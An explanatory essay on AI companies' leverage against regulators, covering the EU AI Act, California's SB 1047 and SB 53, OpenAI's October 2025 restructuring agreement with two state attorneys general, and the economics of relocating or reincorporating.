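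The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so some lawyers doubt that it covers these incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission is pressing a point that the law leaves unclear, as the Commerce Department did when it treated access to Claude as an export. By mid-October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* pointed out. The companies answered the first round of questions, and neither is known to have threatened to leave Europe.

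### When leaving the EU would pay

A developer should stay in the EU if its profit there exceeds the cost of compliance plus the expected fines. In symbols, it stays if

s × m × R > C + p × 0.03 × R,

where R is worldwide revenue, s is the EU's share of it, m is the fraction of EU revenue left after the cost of serving customers there, C is the yearly cost of compliance and p is the yearly chance of the maximum fine.

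Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $44 billion at a yearly rate, so the maximum fine would be $1.3 billion. The table assumes that 15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from the EU. Meta's annual report put Europe at about 23 per cent of its revenue in 2024, but that includes Britain and other countries outside the EU. The table also assumes that half of Anthropic's EU revenue is profit, which makes the EU worth $3.3 billion a year to the company. The costs in the table are also invented.

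| Situation | Yearly cost of staying | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs $200 million; 10% chance of the maximum fine | $0.33 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| Compliance costs $200 million; the maximum fine every year | $1.5 billion | +$1.8 billion |
| A rule costs the company a tenth of its worldwide revenue | $4.4 billion | −$1.1 billion |

Anthropic should stay in the EU even if it had to pay the maximum fine every year. In that case, it would be better off leaving only if the EU provided less than about 7 per cent of its revenue. In the case shown in the first row, the threshold is 1.5 per cent. The true thresholds are probably lower, because a multinational customer with offices in Paris may want one supplier for all its staff and switch suppliers everywhere if Anthropic withdraws Claude from Europe.

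Paying a fine doesn't entitle a developer to keep breaking the rules, since the Commission can also restrict the model. If a restriction shut the developer out of the whole market, it would cost the same $3.3 billion a year as leaving. The developer therefore has little reason to leave first, because if it stayed it could challenge the restriction in court and keep selling if the court suspended it. A ban on a leading model is also less likely than a fine, because it would hurt European companies.

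The third row shows when a developer might leave. A documentation duty costs about the same regardless of the company's sales elsewhere, but a duty that changes how the company trains its models affects what it offers in every country. The developer would first try to make a separate European version. This is easy if the law requires a filter or an age check, but much harder if it restricts training data, since removing Europeans' personal data may mean retraining the model. This could explain why data protection law has delayed more models than the AI Act has.

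Delaying one model is much cheaper than leaving. Suppose a new model would increase Anthropic's EU sales by a tenth. A 71-day delay, like that of Claude 3 Opus, would cost about $65 million in profit, so the company should wait if waiting saves it more than that in legal costs and risk. For a free model like Llama, even a small legal risk can outweigh the lost profit.

### The warnings against SB 1047

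In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned Wiener in an August 2024 letter that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The letter contained no threat to move OpenAI, though Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. Wiener replied that leaving would make no difference, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had obtained several amendments to the bill, also dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theatre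 and a negotiating tactic.

American states can regulate what companies sell within their borders even if the companies make it elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California forbid the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from farms in other states. A developer that moved to Texas would still have to obey California's rules for the models it offered to Californians. It might have had a somewhat better case against the parts of SB 1047 that applied before training began, because the conduct they regulated could take place entirely in Texas.

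To escape a Californian law that applies to developers with customers in the state, a company has to give up those customers, in a state that accounts for about 14 per cent of the American economy. It would face the same decision in leaving the EU. Moving only the headquarters would hurt California, which would lose jobs and the income tax of some very well-paid people. But the company would pay for the move and remain subject to the law, so officials have good reason to doubt that it would go.

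Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their cost and size rather than their use, and could miss smaller but equally dangerous ones. He also noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so he may have worried about losing some. But he had also heard from investors, open-source programmers and several of the state's members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, most of whom argued that the bill would stifle innovation.

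Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It was cheaper to comply with than SB 1047, and the industry opposed it much less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice have become law. New York weakened its own frontier AI bill in December 2025, although none of the leading developers has its headquarters there. The bills' requirements and ordinary lobbying therefore seem to have mattered more than the risk of relocation.

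### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plans

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise how nonprofits use their assets. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates, were already reviewing its plans. Either could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. After pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

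According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring, on which $19 billion in funding depended. OpenAI never openly threatened to leave, and said it had no plans to do so. It was then one of the fastest-growing office tenants in San Francisco and had leased about 800,000 square feet, according to Bisnow.

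Leaving California might not have ended Bonta's authority over OpenAI. The state claims authority over nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there, and OpenAI's offices, staff and customers would have given him grounds to continue. A dispute over moving the assets could also have delayed the restructuring, and with it the $19 billion. Some legal questions remained open. In a May letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) noted that its opponents had raised arguments about the scope of his authority and whether Californian or Delaware law applied. But Jennings would have kept her authority over a Delaware nonprofit wherever it had its offices.

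### What OpenAI conceded and promised

In a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring if the company kept a list of promises. Jennings announced very similar terms the next day. The table compares these terms with the original plan. It draws mainly on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who had opposed that plan.

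| | OpenAI's plan in December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit has only a minority shareholder's powers | The nonprofit appoints all the directors |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors may weigh the mission against profit | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Power to halt a release | None for the nonprofit | The nonprofit's safety committee has it |
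| The nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | About $130 billion, or 26% |
| Attorneys general | Almost no oversight of the business | Regular meetings and notice of major changes |

OpenAI also gained a lot. Investors' profits are no longer capped, and the nonprofit lost its special right to govern artificial general intelligence. The critics still considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan.

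OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the business in California, but "subject to" the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission and the directors' duties under Delaware law. A board could therefore move the headquarters if it decided that this served the mission better. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a move, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the plan. The memorandum doesn't require his approval for a move, whereas US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh.

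OpenAI would still be bound by its other promises if it moved. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes about it. Bonta nevertheless told Fortune (2025) that he had secured a commitment that OpenAI would remain "right here in California". If OpenAI never intended to leave, the reports of a possible move let it offer him something he valued while giving up almost nothing. But it had conceded nonprofit control four months before those reports, and there is no public sign that they led to easier terms.

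Bonta and his successors keep some influence over how OpenAI handles safety. The nonprofit's strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year and the company's senior managers every quarter, and the nonprofit must give notice before it consents to a change of control or mission. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Charity law thus gives two state officials an indirect say over OpenAI's releases, without any statute on AI.

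This oversight has several weak points. All but one of the nonprofit's directors initially also sat on the company's board, and the memorandum required only one more director to serve solely on the nonprofit's board within a year. Outside shareholders can vote by a two-thirds majority to remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. The safety committee's powers depend partly on a 2024 document that is not public. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence. The law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg write in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that the nonprofit now benefits when the business earns more, and can spend the money on other good causes.

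### When moving between states does work

Some technology companies have moved their headquarters out of California. Tesla moved to Texas in 2021, and in July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would follow, citing a Californian law on transgender pupils. He publicly supported SB 1047 the next month, so he was not protesting against AI regulation. Tesla kept its large factory in California and in 2023 made Palo Alto its engineering headquarters, so much of its business remained under Californian law.

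Companies have much more leverage over Delaware. The law of the state where a company is incorporated generally governs disputes between its shareholders and directors, even if the company has no offices there. A company can reincorporate in another state with some paperwork and a shareholder vote. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in June 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package. In early 2025, news outlets reported that Meta was considering a similar move. That March, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with controlling owners.

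Delaware depends on fees from companies registered there for a large part of its budget, and its governor and legislators openly wanted to stop more of them from leaving. The threat to leave was credible because moving was cheap and would have freed a company from most of the rules it disliked. By contrast, California's AI safety law still applies to a developer that moves to Texas, as long as it does business with Californians.
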